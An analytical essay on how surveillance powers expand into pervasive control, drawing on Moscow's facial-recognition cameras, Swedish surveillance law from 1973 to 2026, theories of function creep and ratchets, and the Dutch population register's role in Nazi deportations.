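# How monitoring drifts into pervasive control: ratchets, early indicators and tripwires in the age of AI

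## What it means for monitoring to drift into control

Monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people's conduct, communications or movements. Tax offices, hospitals and police forces all do it, mostly for reasons few people would dispute. Under pervasive control, monitoring covers most of life and those in power use it to deter or punish opposition. Monitoring can turn into pervasive control gradually, as when a government gains a power to monitor people for a narrow purpose, finds further uses for it, and some years later can use it against its critics.

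Moscow's street cameras are a well-documented recent case of this drift. By September 2017 the city had connected more than 3,000 of them to live facial recognition, software that compares passing faces with stored photographs. Officials said the network would help residents by catching criminals, enforcing quarantine and even letting passengers pay their fares, according to Bloomberg Law's *In Moscow, Big Brother Is Watching and Recognizing Protesters* (2021). The cameras did some of this. At the 2018 football World Cup about 500 linked cameras led to some 180 detentions in several cities, according to a company chief cited in OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022). Human Rights Watch's *Moscow Silently Expands Surveillance of Citizens* (2020) reported that by March 2020 the city was using the cameras to keep quarantined people indoors. According to The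 Moscow Times (2021), a metro spokesman promised in February 2021 that a new batch of cameras would not trace specific individuals, but an unnamed law enforcement official had said earlier that month that facial recognition had already picked out regular protesters ahead of rallies for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political detentions, counted at least 454 cases in 2021 in which police came for protesters after the event, 363 of them over one pro-Navalny rally on 21 April. The group attributes the rise in such cases to facial recognition and social media monitoring. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) reports that the authorities were using the technology the next year to find men avoiding the draft for the war in Ukraine. By October 2025, police were using it to detain men who had only contested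 their draft orders in court, according to a rights group cited in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025).

Russian police appear to have used facial recognition against a protester before any quarantine. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel, identified him within two days although the pictures did not include his name, and arrested him in the metro a week after the ride. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to announce his demonstration beforehand. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used facial recognition, since Russia did not deny it and offered no other explanation, and found violations of his rights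 to private life and free expression. The Court warned of a chilling effect, meaning a reduction in lawful speech, reading or association caused by the belief that one may be watched. It also observed that Russian law did not limit the purposes of facial recognition or the categories of people police could seek with it. Police could therefore use the cameras to find a lone protester without any change in the law. The camera network still grew, to about 175,000 cameras by September 2020, as did the range of people the authorities thought worth finding.

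### Function creep and repurposing

Such a history is usually called function creep. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had analysed the concept until the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops did so in *The concept of function creep* (2021), which defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

The definition is easiest to read from the end. A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which depends more on agreement than on engineering. Moscow's software compares a face with photographs in the same way whether the police want a murderer or a man with a cardboard figure, but these are different activities. "Data-processing system" means that the definition covers camera networks and patient registers but not tools such as hammers. "Transformative" means that the system begins to do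 a different kind of thing. Using cameras meant for finding robbers to search for demonstrators would be such a change, while adding another thousand cameras to find robbers would only be growth.

"Imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", not "change". People may see that a system is expanding and still miss that it has become something else, which is why Koops describes creep as a change that looks linear but is not. The word "therewith" then links the objection to the fact that the transformation went unnoticed. In a longer summary of the argument, Koops distinguishes creep from innovation in the same way, since with creep the people responsible have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change calls for discussion. The new use need not be bad, but somebody is owed a discussion of it that has not taken place.

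Repurposing is a broader and simpler idea. It means using an existing record or system for something other than its original purpose, whether the change is gradual or sudden. It can happen openly. American states built prescription databases to help doctors see what their patients were already taking, and some later passed laws that gave the police access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* calls this function creep, but the label fits badly under Koops's definition, because an open vote by a legislature is a perceptible change. The label also fits badly for the quarantine patrols in Moscow, because the city announced them.

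A system can also change in ways that "expansion" does not describe. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses "function creep" only for a system that does more than its designers intended, and "drift" for one that keeps its official purpose while its balance shifts, for example from supporting welfare claimants towards controlling them. In ordinary use, "drift" covers both, and this wider sense is more useful for following a power over decades because the two kinds of change tend to occur together.

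Kornweitz raises a sharper objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. The essay argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally work. Developers build facial recognition and similar tools to be adaptable, and the option of new uses is a core feature. In Kornweitz's view, calling a new use "creep" therefore wrongly implies that someone had the system under control and that an unwelcome use is a malfunction. Kornweitz adds that those with power decide what counts as the system's purpose. European data protection law confines personal data to specified purposes, but on this view it doesn't help much, because police and intelligence agencies can override the restriction in the name of national security.

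Fear of a new use can do harm even before that use exists. When the World Food Programme, the United Nations agency that distributes food aid, announced a partnership with the data analytics and defence firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for suppliers of data to American agencies and retaliate. They feared this even though, according to the programme, Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data.

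This criticism of Koops is only partly fair. Kornweitz reads the definition as one about technical properties, yet Koops lists policy spillovers and slippery-slope arguments as concepts closely related to creep, and the word "contestable" allows for disputes over who sets the purpose. Kornweitz's main point still holds, and Wisman makes a similar argument in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, that European policy on internet-connected household devices steers towards capturing everyday behaviour. If repurposing is routine, a new use alone is poor evidence that abuse is coming. Driving licences, an example of creep given in *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa*, began as a traffic-safety measure and became general identity documents, and in most places this harmed nobody. Kornweitz even describes a beneficial case, in which researchers used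 a hospital risk-scoring system for a purpose its designers had not planned and showed that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white ones.

### Three ways for a power to grow

Markus Naarttijärvi, who studied the preparatory works behind Swedish surveillance law from 1945 to 2013, offers a finer test than asking whether the purpose of monitoring has changed. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes growth along three axes. Depth is how detailed a picture monitoring gives of a person. Width is the range of people, groups or phenomena it may cover. The third axis is the strength of the safeguards against abuse. Most talk of function creep concerns width, but a power can also grow a great deal through greater depth or weaker safeguards.

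Suppose a city allows its police to record the number plates of vehicles in the centre, keep the record for thirty days, and search it to investigate serious crime if a senior officer approves. In the first year, two constables stand at a bridge and write down 2,000 plates a day in notebooks. The record holds 60,000 lines, and tracing one car through it takes a clerk an afternoon. Twenty years later, 400 cameras each read 5,000 plates a day. The record now holds 60 million lines, a thousand times as many, and a search takes a second. The record shows where a driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and which other cars regularly appear at the same address.

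The rule is the same, but new technology has greatly changed the depth of the monitoring. Its width has also grown, from the drivers who happened to cross one bridge to nearly everyone with a car. The third axis has moved too, because the afternoon a clerk spent on each search was itself a safeguard. Detectives didn't ask for searches on a whim when each one took that much work. The legislators who wrote the rule never thought of the labour as a protection, so nobody noticed when it disappeared. Something similar happened in Sweden. By Naarttijärvi's account, lawmakers there kept reusing, almost word for word, a privacy risk assessment that suited the registration of dialled numbers in the 1960s, long after phones had begun to reveal their owners' location by the minute.

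The city council can also amend the text. If it adds unpaid parking fines to serious crime as a permitted purpose, it widens the power in a way that any newspaper can report. If it removes the requirement for a senior officer's approval because approval slows urgent cases, the stated purpose stays the same but the limit weakens. Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback and thinks it is less likely to attract public attention because the detail is legal and technical. The requirement may also stay in the text while the officer signs every request without reading it. It is then a symbolic safeguard, which exists on paper but does not constrain use in practice.

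### Other routes to the same end

Pervasive control can arise without drift. A faction may seize power quickly and inherit registers and cameras that an earlier government built in good faith. Past use of those systems may have been blameless, with no trend to serve as a warning. The danger then depends on how much the records hold and how quickly the new rulers could repurpose them. Other regimes build a surveillance state openly. When informants in North Korea's vast network report fellow citizens for suspected subversion, they are doing what the network was set up to do.

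Moscow is a mixed case of drift. The April 2017 decree on transport security that the European Court examined already called for metro cameras able to identify "target persons". It is therefore at least half right to say that nothing drifted, and that an authoritarian government bought a tool and used it as such governments do. This limits the case's value as evidence, because a warning sign known only from states that were already repressive may be useless in a state that is not.

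### Two meanings of "AI monitoring"

In one sense the phrase means AI that watches people, as in Moscow. In the invented city, this AI would replace the clerk. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, cuts their cost and makes it harder to tell who is accountable, though it does not originate them.

In the other sense, monitoring means watching how people use AI. A company or a state may keep and examine the questions people ask a chatbot, or trace who is behind an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The stated reason is usually safety, since a few users may want help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Unlike camera footage, these records can include half-formed thoughts that a person has told nobody else.

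Drift is possible in this second sense too, and designers have begun to take it into account. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in China that would keep users anonymous while letting an authority trace them through a legal process. The paper acknowledges that an authority allowed to trace users for serious crimes might over time extend tracing to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring a legal process helps only while the law stays narrow, and no technical protocol can keep the law narrow. Drift in both senses is often possible in one system, because a company with millions of users will generally have an AI model read the conversations.

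### A claim that evidence could refute

An early indicator is an observable fact that precedes abuse and makes it more likely. A candidate from the Moscow case is that Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, which a lawyer could have established without waiting for an arrest. A tripwire is a condition fixed in advance whose breach triggers a defined response, such as expiry, review or suspension. The invented city would have one if its rule required the cameras to be switched off as soon as an audit found a search unrelated to serious crime. A sunset clause works on the same principle, ending a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Unlike a tripwire, an indicator leaves someone to decide whether to act, and that person may work for the agency under suspicion.

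Such devices are meant to prevent ratchets and power concentration. A ratchet is a process in which powers expand under pressure and do not return to their earlier level when the pressure ends. Power concentration is a shift of control over decisions, force or resources to a few people, beyond the reach of ordinary checks. Monitoring can aid this shift by letting those few people identify anyone organising against them.

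The worry about drift can be stated as a testable claim that some observable facts come before abuse more often than they come before harmless use. Abuse here means using monitoring to deter or punish lawful opposition. Testing the claim requires looking at harmless systems as well as abusive ones, which people tend to forget. Suppose eight in ten monitoring systems that ended in abuse lacked an audit log. If seven in ten of the systems that stayed harmless also lacked one, a missing log is almost worthless as a warning. If only two in ten did, a missing log multiplies the odds of abuse by four (0.8 divided by 0.2).

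If one system in twenty goes bad, a warning sign that quadruples the odds raises them from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 per cent. Roughly five out of six systems with the sign would never have harmed anyone, so the sign is a good reason to audit a system but a weak reason to close it. Defenders of monitoring are right to insist that closing them all would be a loss. In the same judgment that found for Glukhin, the European Court held it beyond dispute that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends to a great extent on modern techniques of identification.

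Real figures of this kind are scarce. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic, found thirty authors who warned of creep. It describes their discussions as largely speculative, because they extrapolated from earlier emergencies, especially the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Researchers rarely study harmless systems, so there are few to compare with the abused ones. The comparison is also unreliable, because a system whose abuse is still secret looks harmless.

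## Why monitoring powers grow more easily than they shrink

The worry about drift depends on monitoring powers growing more easily than they shrink. If they shrank as often and as far as they grew, officials might still abuse them occasionally, but there would be no long drift towards control. The usual argument for this asymmetry has four premises, none of which requires anyone to want pervasive control. First, crises raise the demand for monitoring. Second, new powers create agencies, budgets and habits, and the people who depend on these defend the powers. Third, repealing a power takes more political effort than renewing it. Fourth, each step becomes a precedent for the next.

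### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the argument its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how American government grew in the twentieth century, largely during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Higgs's typical episode begins with ordinary growth, followed by a sudden expansion, a plateau, a retrenchment and then ordinary growth again. Emergency powers shrink during the retrenchment, but not to the level that ordinary growth would have reached by then, and the ratchet refers to this lasting gap. Higgs cared less about spending than about the scope of authority. A police force that may now tap the phones of people it does not suspect of any crime has gained a new kind of authority, which it would not get by hiring fifty more detectives.

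On this account, people want the government to act at once in an emergency, and few outsiders know enough to propose an alternative, so officials have unusually wide discretion. They also prefer measures whose burden the public cannot easily measure. Conscription, for example, costs the treasury less than paying volunteers what they would ask for, and the conscripts bear the difference. The burden of monitoring is even harder to see, because people aren't charged when the police search their phone records, and most never learn of the search.

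Once the emergency ends, the new arrangements have defenders. Mamulashvili, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard in 2025–26, describes how agencies build new sources of data into their budgets, workflows and performance targets, then defend them as efficient rather than necessary. Ukraine, for example, adapted Diia, a platform for public services, to wartime identity checks, aid distribution and reports from citizens. Mamulashvili accepts that the war justified this but fears that the tools will outlast it, though that is still a forecast. Higgs thought that officials' self-interest was only part of the explanation, because people who have lived under emergency controls without seeing the predicted horrors become readier to accept such controls in peacetime.

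Repeal is harder than renewal because it carries more political risk. In Harvard National Security Journal's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (2013), Austen Givens imagines a legislator who leads the repeal of an anti-terrorism law a week before an attack. Voters would blame the legislator even if the law could not have prevented the attack. A legislator who votes to renew an unnecessary law runs no comparable risk, because the harm is spread thinly over many people and is often secret. Givens also says that some of these laws survive because they work.

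### How one step makes the next likelier

The fourth premise needs explaining, because passing one law does not oblige a parliament to pass another. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) uses the term "slippery slope" for any case where a decision you might welcome materially raises the chance that other people will later make one you oppose. The later decision need only become more likely, as Rizzo and Whitman also stress in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. A clear line between the two decisions offers little reassurance if the people deciding later would prefer to draw it elsewhere.

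Volokh uses a hypothetical city to show how paying for a modest surveillance scheme can make a broader one easier to pass. The city is considering street cameras whose tapes the police would soon wipe. Twenty per cent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. However, 30 per cent of each pro-camera group think the equipment is too expensive. The modest scheme passes with 56 per cent, while the full scheme would have won only 42. A few years later, the cameras are in place and cost is no longer an objection, so the full scheme passes with 60 per cent, though no voter has changed their mind about privacy. Those who wanted only the modest scheme have lost that option, unless a constitution forbids the expansion or the city deliberately bought cameras that cannot support it. The result depends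 on the invented shares. If only 45 per cent had wanted the full scheme, it would have failed even after the cameras were paid for.

A law can also change attitudes. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to record the numbers a person dialled. In 2001, when Congress was debating similar tracking of email and web use, Volokh noticed that people on both sides mostly took the telephone ruling as correct and argued over how closely the internet resembled it. People short of time can reasonably treat an existing law as some evidence that its principle is sound. Surveillance law is complicated, and Volokh conjectures that people defer to existing law most on complicated subjects, when they trust the legal system and have no strong views of their own.

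Some expansions of monitoring meet little resistance because each step is small. In 2001 Tim Butz, of the Nebraska branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed cameras for catching traffic offenders and asked whether cameras in buses, city parks or restrooms would be next. That can sound extreme to a voter thinking about dangerous drivers. Most people limit how much attention they give an issue and like to seem moderate, and Volokh adds that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. A government can then reach, through a series of small steps, a result that it could not have won in one vote.

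Political momentum arises because legislators do not know how many votes a cause has, so they estimate its support from its last result. Volokh's example is American gun control, but monitoring offers a possible parallel. When Justitieutskottet, the justice committee of the Swedish parliament, backed wider preventive wiretapping in 2023, three smaller parties entered reservations and the Social Democrats, the largest party, did not. Any legislator thinking of resisting the next bill could see that few others were likely to join. That bill came within a year, but momentum may have had nothing to do with it, because a single inquiry had prepared both expansions (Utredningen om preventiva tvångsmedel, *Utökade möjligheter att använda preventiva tvångsmedel 2*, 2023).

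### A simple model of drift

A small model, with invented numbers, makes the asymmetry easier to see. Give a monitoring power a score for its reach. In each decade a crisis raises the score by *u* with probability *p*, and in the calm between crises parliament lowers it by *d* with probability *q*. The expected drift per decade is then

*pu* − *qd*.

Let *p* be 0.5, *u* 10 points and *d* 8 points. Suppose that in the calm there is a 10 per cent chance that a majority will work to repeal the power, a 60 per cent chance that a majority will work to keep it, and a 30 per cent chance that nobody cares enough to do either. Under an ordinary law, the power stays if nobody acts, so *q* is 0.1 and the drift is 5 − 0.8, or 4.2 points a decade. With a sunset clause, the power expires if nobody acts, so *q* rises to 0.4 and the drift falls to 5 − 3.2, or 1.8 points a decade. The drift falls even though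 opinions are the same, because people who want to keep the power now have to work to renew it.

In this example, expiry slows the growth but does not stop it. Drift reaches zero only when *qd* equals *pu*, which here requires *q* to be 0.625. Expiry also helps much less if renewal becomes a habit. If the chance that a majority works to keep the power rises to 85 per cent, *q* is 0.15 and drift rises back to 3.8. Legislators may also accept a broader power because it is temporary. If this raises *u* to 13, with *q* at 0.4, drift is 3.3 and most of the benefit is lost.

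The model assumes that a rise in one decade does not affect *p* or *u* in the next. If Higgs and Volokh are right, it makes *p* or *u* larger, and growth speeds up. Rivalry between states could have the same effect. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce research on American policy towards China in which each country's expansion serves as a crisis for the other, leaving less room for retrenchment. They also introduce work that explains why nuclear arsenals began to shrink in the mid-1960s, so expansion driven by rivalry can also reverse.

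### Sweden from 1973 to 2019

Swedish legislators explain their reasons at length in published preparatory works, so we can trace one exception over half a century. It began with a 1973 act on preventing violence with an international background. That act introduced special provisions against terrorism into Swedish law, according to Regeringen's *2005 års redogörelse för tillämpningen av lagen (1991:572) om särskild utlänningskontroll* (2005), a yearly government report to parliament. The act covered foreigners whom the authorities believed to belong to a terrorist organisation but could not deport, because international law forbids sending people back to persecution. With a court order, the police could tap their phones to prevent crimes, even when there was no crime to investigate.

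In a normal year this meant between zero and three people, as Naarttijärvi notes on Verfassungsblog. Legislators said openly that they were departing from established safeguards, and they accepted this because the group was tiny and its members were already liable to deportation.

The assassination of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986 was the kind of crisis that would be expected to expand monitoring powers. A parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and to foreigners who were not facing deportation, but refused in 1988. It reasoned that the act already required so little evidence that nobody could justify acting on even weaker suspicions. In its view, only Sweden's right to decide which foreigners could stay justified the existing exception. It wrote: "To make further exceptions is out of the question." Another inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 1989,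 although it acknowledged that terrorist acts remained frequent and widespread.

The refusals held until after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London. According to a document from the Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, no terrorist attack specifically targeted Sweden or its interests in the year to June 2005. The Security Service rated the risk of a direct attack as limited, but saw a raised risk to some other countries' interests in Sweden.

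In March 2006 the Swedish government proposed letting the police tap phones, monitor calls, hide cameras and inspect mail to prevent certain very serious crimes (Regeringen, *Åtgärder för att förhindra vissa särskilt allvarliga brott*, 2006). These powers would no longer depend on a deportation order. Members of the opposition Moderate party responded with a motion that requested more parliamentary control of secret measures but did not ask parliament to reject the proposal (Ask, *med anledning av prop. 2005/06:177*, 2006). The proposal became the 2007 Prevention Act.

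According to Naarttijärvi, the government defended the act as neither unprecedented nor a significant departure, since the rules on foreigners facing deportation already allowed such measures. Those rules had been tolerable in 1973 because they affected almost nobody. The government cited them without mentioning this, and passed over two inquiries that had considered and rejected this kind of extension. Naarttijärvi finds that later reforms followed the same pattern, with lawmakers each time able to point to an earlier example to show that nothing exceptional was happening.

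A 2012 act gave law enforcement agencies access to stored communications data, including where a phone had been, without requiring them to suspect a particular person. The data only had to be of "particular importance" for preventing, deterring or detecting crimes that could bring two years or more in prison. The agencies authorised their own requests, partly because the government thought courts were ill-suited to intelligence work. Prosecutors took over authorisation in 2019, after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

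In 2015 lawmakers lowered the threshold in the 2007 act. The act had required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit one of the listed crimes, and membership of an organisation was not enough. An evaluation found this test hard to meet. Evidence of future crimes was scarce, and where it existed the police could usually open an ordinary investigation into preparations for a crime. Lawmakers concluded that the test was too strict, although the same findings could have suggested that the act was largely unnecessary. They replaced the test with a "significant risk" that the person would engage in such crime. If an organisation posed that risk, it was now enough that someone who belonged to it or acted for it "may be likely" to support the activity.

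Signals intelligence powers grew in smaller steps. In 2008 Sweden's parliament allowed the FRA, the defence agency that intercepts communications, to collect from fibre-optic cables crossing the border. After fierce protests, the government separated military intelligence from policing. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection. In 2013 both gained the power to direct it, but in exchange they could no longer receive intelligence on matters under criminal investigation.

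The government reasonably came to see that limit as impractical, because the FRA would have had to stop reporting on a planned attack once suspicions became strong enough to open an investigation. In 2019 a rule against using the reports in criminal investigations replaced the limit. Each change fixed a practical problem with the one before. After eleven years the police could both direct the collection and receive reports during an investigation, and the boundary drawn in response to the protests had largely disappeared.

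### Sweden since 2022

The next expansions concerned gangs. In April 2023, the justice ministry's *Hemliga tvångsmedel* (Justitiedepartementet, 2023) showed that fatal shootings had risen from 17 in 2011 to more than 40 a year by the end of the decade, and linked gun violence to criminal networks. In June, the government's bill, also titled *Hemliga tvångsmedel* (Regeringen, 2023), gave crime within those networks as a main reason for letting the authorities use secret measures more widely.

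The changes, which took effect on 1 October 2023, widened preventive surveillance and let a court tie permission for bugging or hidden cameras to a suspect instead of a place. They also let investigators repurpose surplus information from secret measures. Justitieutskottet, the parliamentary justice committee, pointed to better oversight and a five-year limit on the wider preventive powers as safeguards. Liljeberg, *med anledning av prop. 2022/23:126 Hemliga tvångsmedel* (2023), a Centre Party motion, sought an evaluation after two years of whether the act was effective, proportionate and legally secure. The committee recommended rejecting the motion.

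That autumn the justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, made the link to the older laws explicit in a speech to the Moderate party conference, *Tal på Moderaternas partistämma 2023*. He called gang members a sort of domestic terrorists and said that the description mattered for choosing the right measures. He argued that parliament should criminalise taking part in criminal networks, as it had already done for terrorist organisations, and noted that the police could now wiretap gangs preventively. Terrorism law, which had begun as an exception for a few foreigners, was now the model for dealing with ordinary, if very violent, crime.

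Less than six months into the five-year experiment, the government proposed a further expansion in Regeringen's *Preventiva tvångsmedel för att förebygga och förhindra allvarliga brott* (2024), and a wider law took effect that September. Meanwhile, another official inquiry was considering whether to make permanent a temporary law on secret data reading, which lets investigators covertly read information in phones and computers. The human rights group Civil Rights Defenders accepted the aim of fighting serious crime, but objected in *Yttrande över Hemlig dataavläsning* (2024) that the inquiry had not weighed privacy carefully enough. It wanted proportionality reassessed because so many other secret powers had grown since the temporary law began. A weakness of reviewing laws one at a time is that each may look modest even when their combined effect is large.

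In the 2025–26 session the justice committee again supported amending the law on secret data reading, as part of a package on children. In Justitieutskottet's *Hemliga och preventiva tvångsmedel när barn under 15 år begår brott*, it backed both secret measures for investigating certain serious crimes by suspects under 15 and preventive measures. Part of the aim was to reduce the risk of children being drawn into crime. A further statute, in force since 1 June 2026 (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), lists serious smuggling of drugs, weapons and explosives. It applies where one may fear that somebody who belongs to or acts for a group will knowingly further its activity. The Swedish verb for "fear" here is the one lawmakers used for the lowered threshold in 2015.

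Some controls remain. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2007:979) om åtgärder för att förhindra vissa* (2025) requires courts to promptly tell an oversight board about their decisions under the 2007 act, and since March 2026 the board has been part of a new agency for security and privacy protection.

In 2026 the government also returned to the two areas of law where this account began. In March, Regeringen's *Signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (2026) proposed a new purpose for signals intelligence and a separate law for war or the danger of war. In May, a further bill from Regeringen (2026) proposed amending the act on foreigners whom the state considers security threats, which succeeded the 1973 act. That bill followed an inquiry report, LSU-utredningen's *Skärpningar i lagen om särskild kontroll av vissa utlänningar och utlänningslagen* (2025), whose title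 begins with the Swedish for "tightenings". In June, the bill in Regeringen's *Sveriges utrikes underrättelsetjänst* (2026) prepared for a new foreign intelligence agency, which is due to open in January 2027 with its own law on personal data. If the second premise is right, that agency will in time defend its own powers.

### How well the premises hold

This history shows Swedish powers growing, which is evidence of the ratchet, but it does not show the authorities using them against lawful opposition.

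A simpler explanation than the ratchet is that the threat grew. This fits the gang laws well, since fatal shootings more than doubled, but it fits the 2007 act less well, given how the Security Service had rated the direct risk. In any case, a growing threat explains why a power expands, whereas the ratchet concerns what happens when the threat recedes. That has not yet been tested for Sweden's gang laws, but it will be in 2028 if the five-year limit of 2023 stands. The case for a ratchet would be stronger if parliament renewed the powers with little argument after a long fall in gang violence, and weaker if it let them lapse.

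Voters may also want these powers. Higgs assumed that governments can often act on their own preferences, but Hall and Yonk note that rival theories trace the growth of government to demand from citizens. The mild response of the main Swedish opposition parties in 2006 and 2023 fits those theories better. If most people want the police to wiretap gangs, a parliament that allows it is doing its job. Volokh could reply that earlier laws had already shaped what people thought acceptable. That is possible, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any inconvenient preference. It is less clear that voters consented to the technical changes. Swedes protested loudly in 2008, but probably few of them heard in 2019 that a limit on the reports had been removed.

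The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whom Givens quotes, consider ratchet explanations "methodologically suspect". They object that these explanations often lack a mechanism, and that even with one, the result need not be bad. Volokh's work largely answers the first objection. The second still holds, because a power can ratchet up to a sensible level as well as past it.

Sweden also fits the first premise poorly. A post on Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that the country avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Higgs's model can account for this because it allows for ordinary growth without a crisis. But the history of Swedish surveillance supports Cowen's objection. The murder of a prime minister led to two refusals, while the changes of 2015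 and 2019 followed from an evaluation and a practical complaint. Crises seem to have mattered in 2007 and, in a slower form, in 2023. Between those years the powers grew through routine maintenance, which someone watching only for emergencies would miss.

The premise about precedent looks stronger, though it is hard to prove. The government cited the 1973 exception in defence of the 2007 act, but that does not show that it needed the precedent. Naarttijärvi observes that most Western states moved in the same direction after 2001, and the Swedish act of 1973 was not a precedent for them. Volokh acknowledges that it is usually very hard to tell whether an earlier law caused a later one or the later one would have passed anyway, which is why the article relies on hypothetical cases.

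A last objection is that slippery slope arguments rule out too much, since almost any law can count as the first step towards something terrible. Creating a police force may lead to arming it, and in some countries has ended in a police state, yet hardly anyone would do without police. In Sweden, applying the argument strictly would have meant leaving two or three suspected terrorists unmonitored in 1973 because of a law that parliament passed 34 years later. Volokh accepts that this objection has force and proposes only a presumption against small steps, which good evidence of a benefit can overturn.

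People may vote down a useful measure only because they fear it will grow. Volokh proposes making the later expansion harder in advance, for example through a constitutional right that courts will enforce. Voters who trust such a limit can then accept the modest measure on its merits. The Swedish committee of 1988 also set a clear limit, but only in a report, and a later government needed just an ordinary majority to go beyond it.

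## Records collected for one purpose and used for another

Sweden widened its powers by passing statutes that anyone could read. A government can repurpose records with less formality, because they have already been collected. Sometimes new rulers take over records that their predecessors kept for harmless reasons. In other cases, the same rulers find another use for records they already hold.

### The Dutch population register

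Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. From 1938 they kept a separate card for each resident, and residents had to report any change of address. H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and help both municipal administration and social research (Seltzer and Anderson, *The Dark Side of Numbers*, 2001).

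After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews from these cards. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who ran the inspectorate of population registers, advised against it. The cards recorded only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the Nazi definition counted Jewish grandparents. Tracing those through older registers would take years. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, uses municipal correspondence to reconstruct what happened next. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their mayor. Very few refused, and many assumed the authorities could find the information anyway.

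Lentz wrote the instructions and checked the returns closely. Of the 526 municipalities that sent in forms, 324 received comments from his office, most often because a mayor's initials were missing. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered and that the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as fully Jewish. Clerks marked those people's cards in the municipal registers with a J and fixed a small clip to the top so they could find the cards quickly. Lentz had also developed a new identity card with a photograph and fingerprint, and officials stamped a J on the cards of Jews. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* notes that the police also used these identity cards to track down resistance fighters and people avoiding forced labour.

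The pre-war register therefore contributed to the deportations mainly by keeping the victims' addresses up to date, and did not identify them by itself. In 1942 municipalities sent new lists of Jewish residents, with exact addresses, to the German office in charge of deportations. Most Jews then received a call-up by post, or police took them from their homes.

Counting people did harm too. Lentz's staff noticed that 18,886 of those classed as fully Jewish had said they were married to non-Jews, which seemed too many. When the occupiers exempted such couples from deportation, they required the couples to declare their marriages again, and by late November 1942 only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes thinks thousands more might have qualified for the exemption without the earlier count.

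Historians disagree about how much the register affected the death rate. About 27 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands survived, compared with 60 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France. J. C. H. Blom gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson report that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. But Croes finds no difference in death rates nationally between Jews of Dutch and German nationality, and reports that hardly anyone of any background failed to register.

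Croes argues mainly from local differences. In the province of Drenthe 20 per cent of Jews survived, and in Zeeland almost 56 per cent. Within Gelderland, the figure was 59 per cent in Aalten and 19 per cent in Winterswijk. Every municipality had registered its Jews in the same way, so Croes concludes that registration cannot explain the low national survival rate. Croes sees a likelier cause in how fiercely the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding. They caught at least 12,000, compared with at most 8,240 caught in Belgium, where a similar number had hidden.

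This conclusion goes further than the data allow. If the register had raised the death rate by twenty percentage points in every town, the rates in Aalten and Winterswijk would still have differed by just as much, and comparing them could not have revealed the increase. The local figures show that registration did not make death certain, but they cannot show whether it made death more likely everywhere.

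Tammes also compared 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where the authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them, the share killed ranged from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent around Kavala in Greece. Where the authorities never registered Jews, at least 90 per cent were killed everywhere except Denmark. If anything, death rates were higher where there was less registration, though this could easily be chance.

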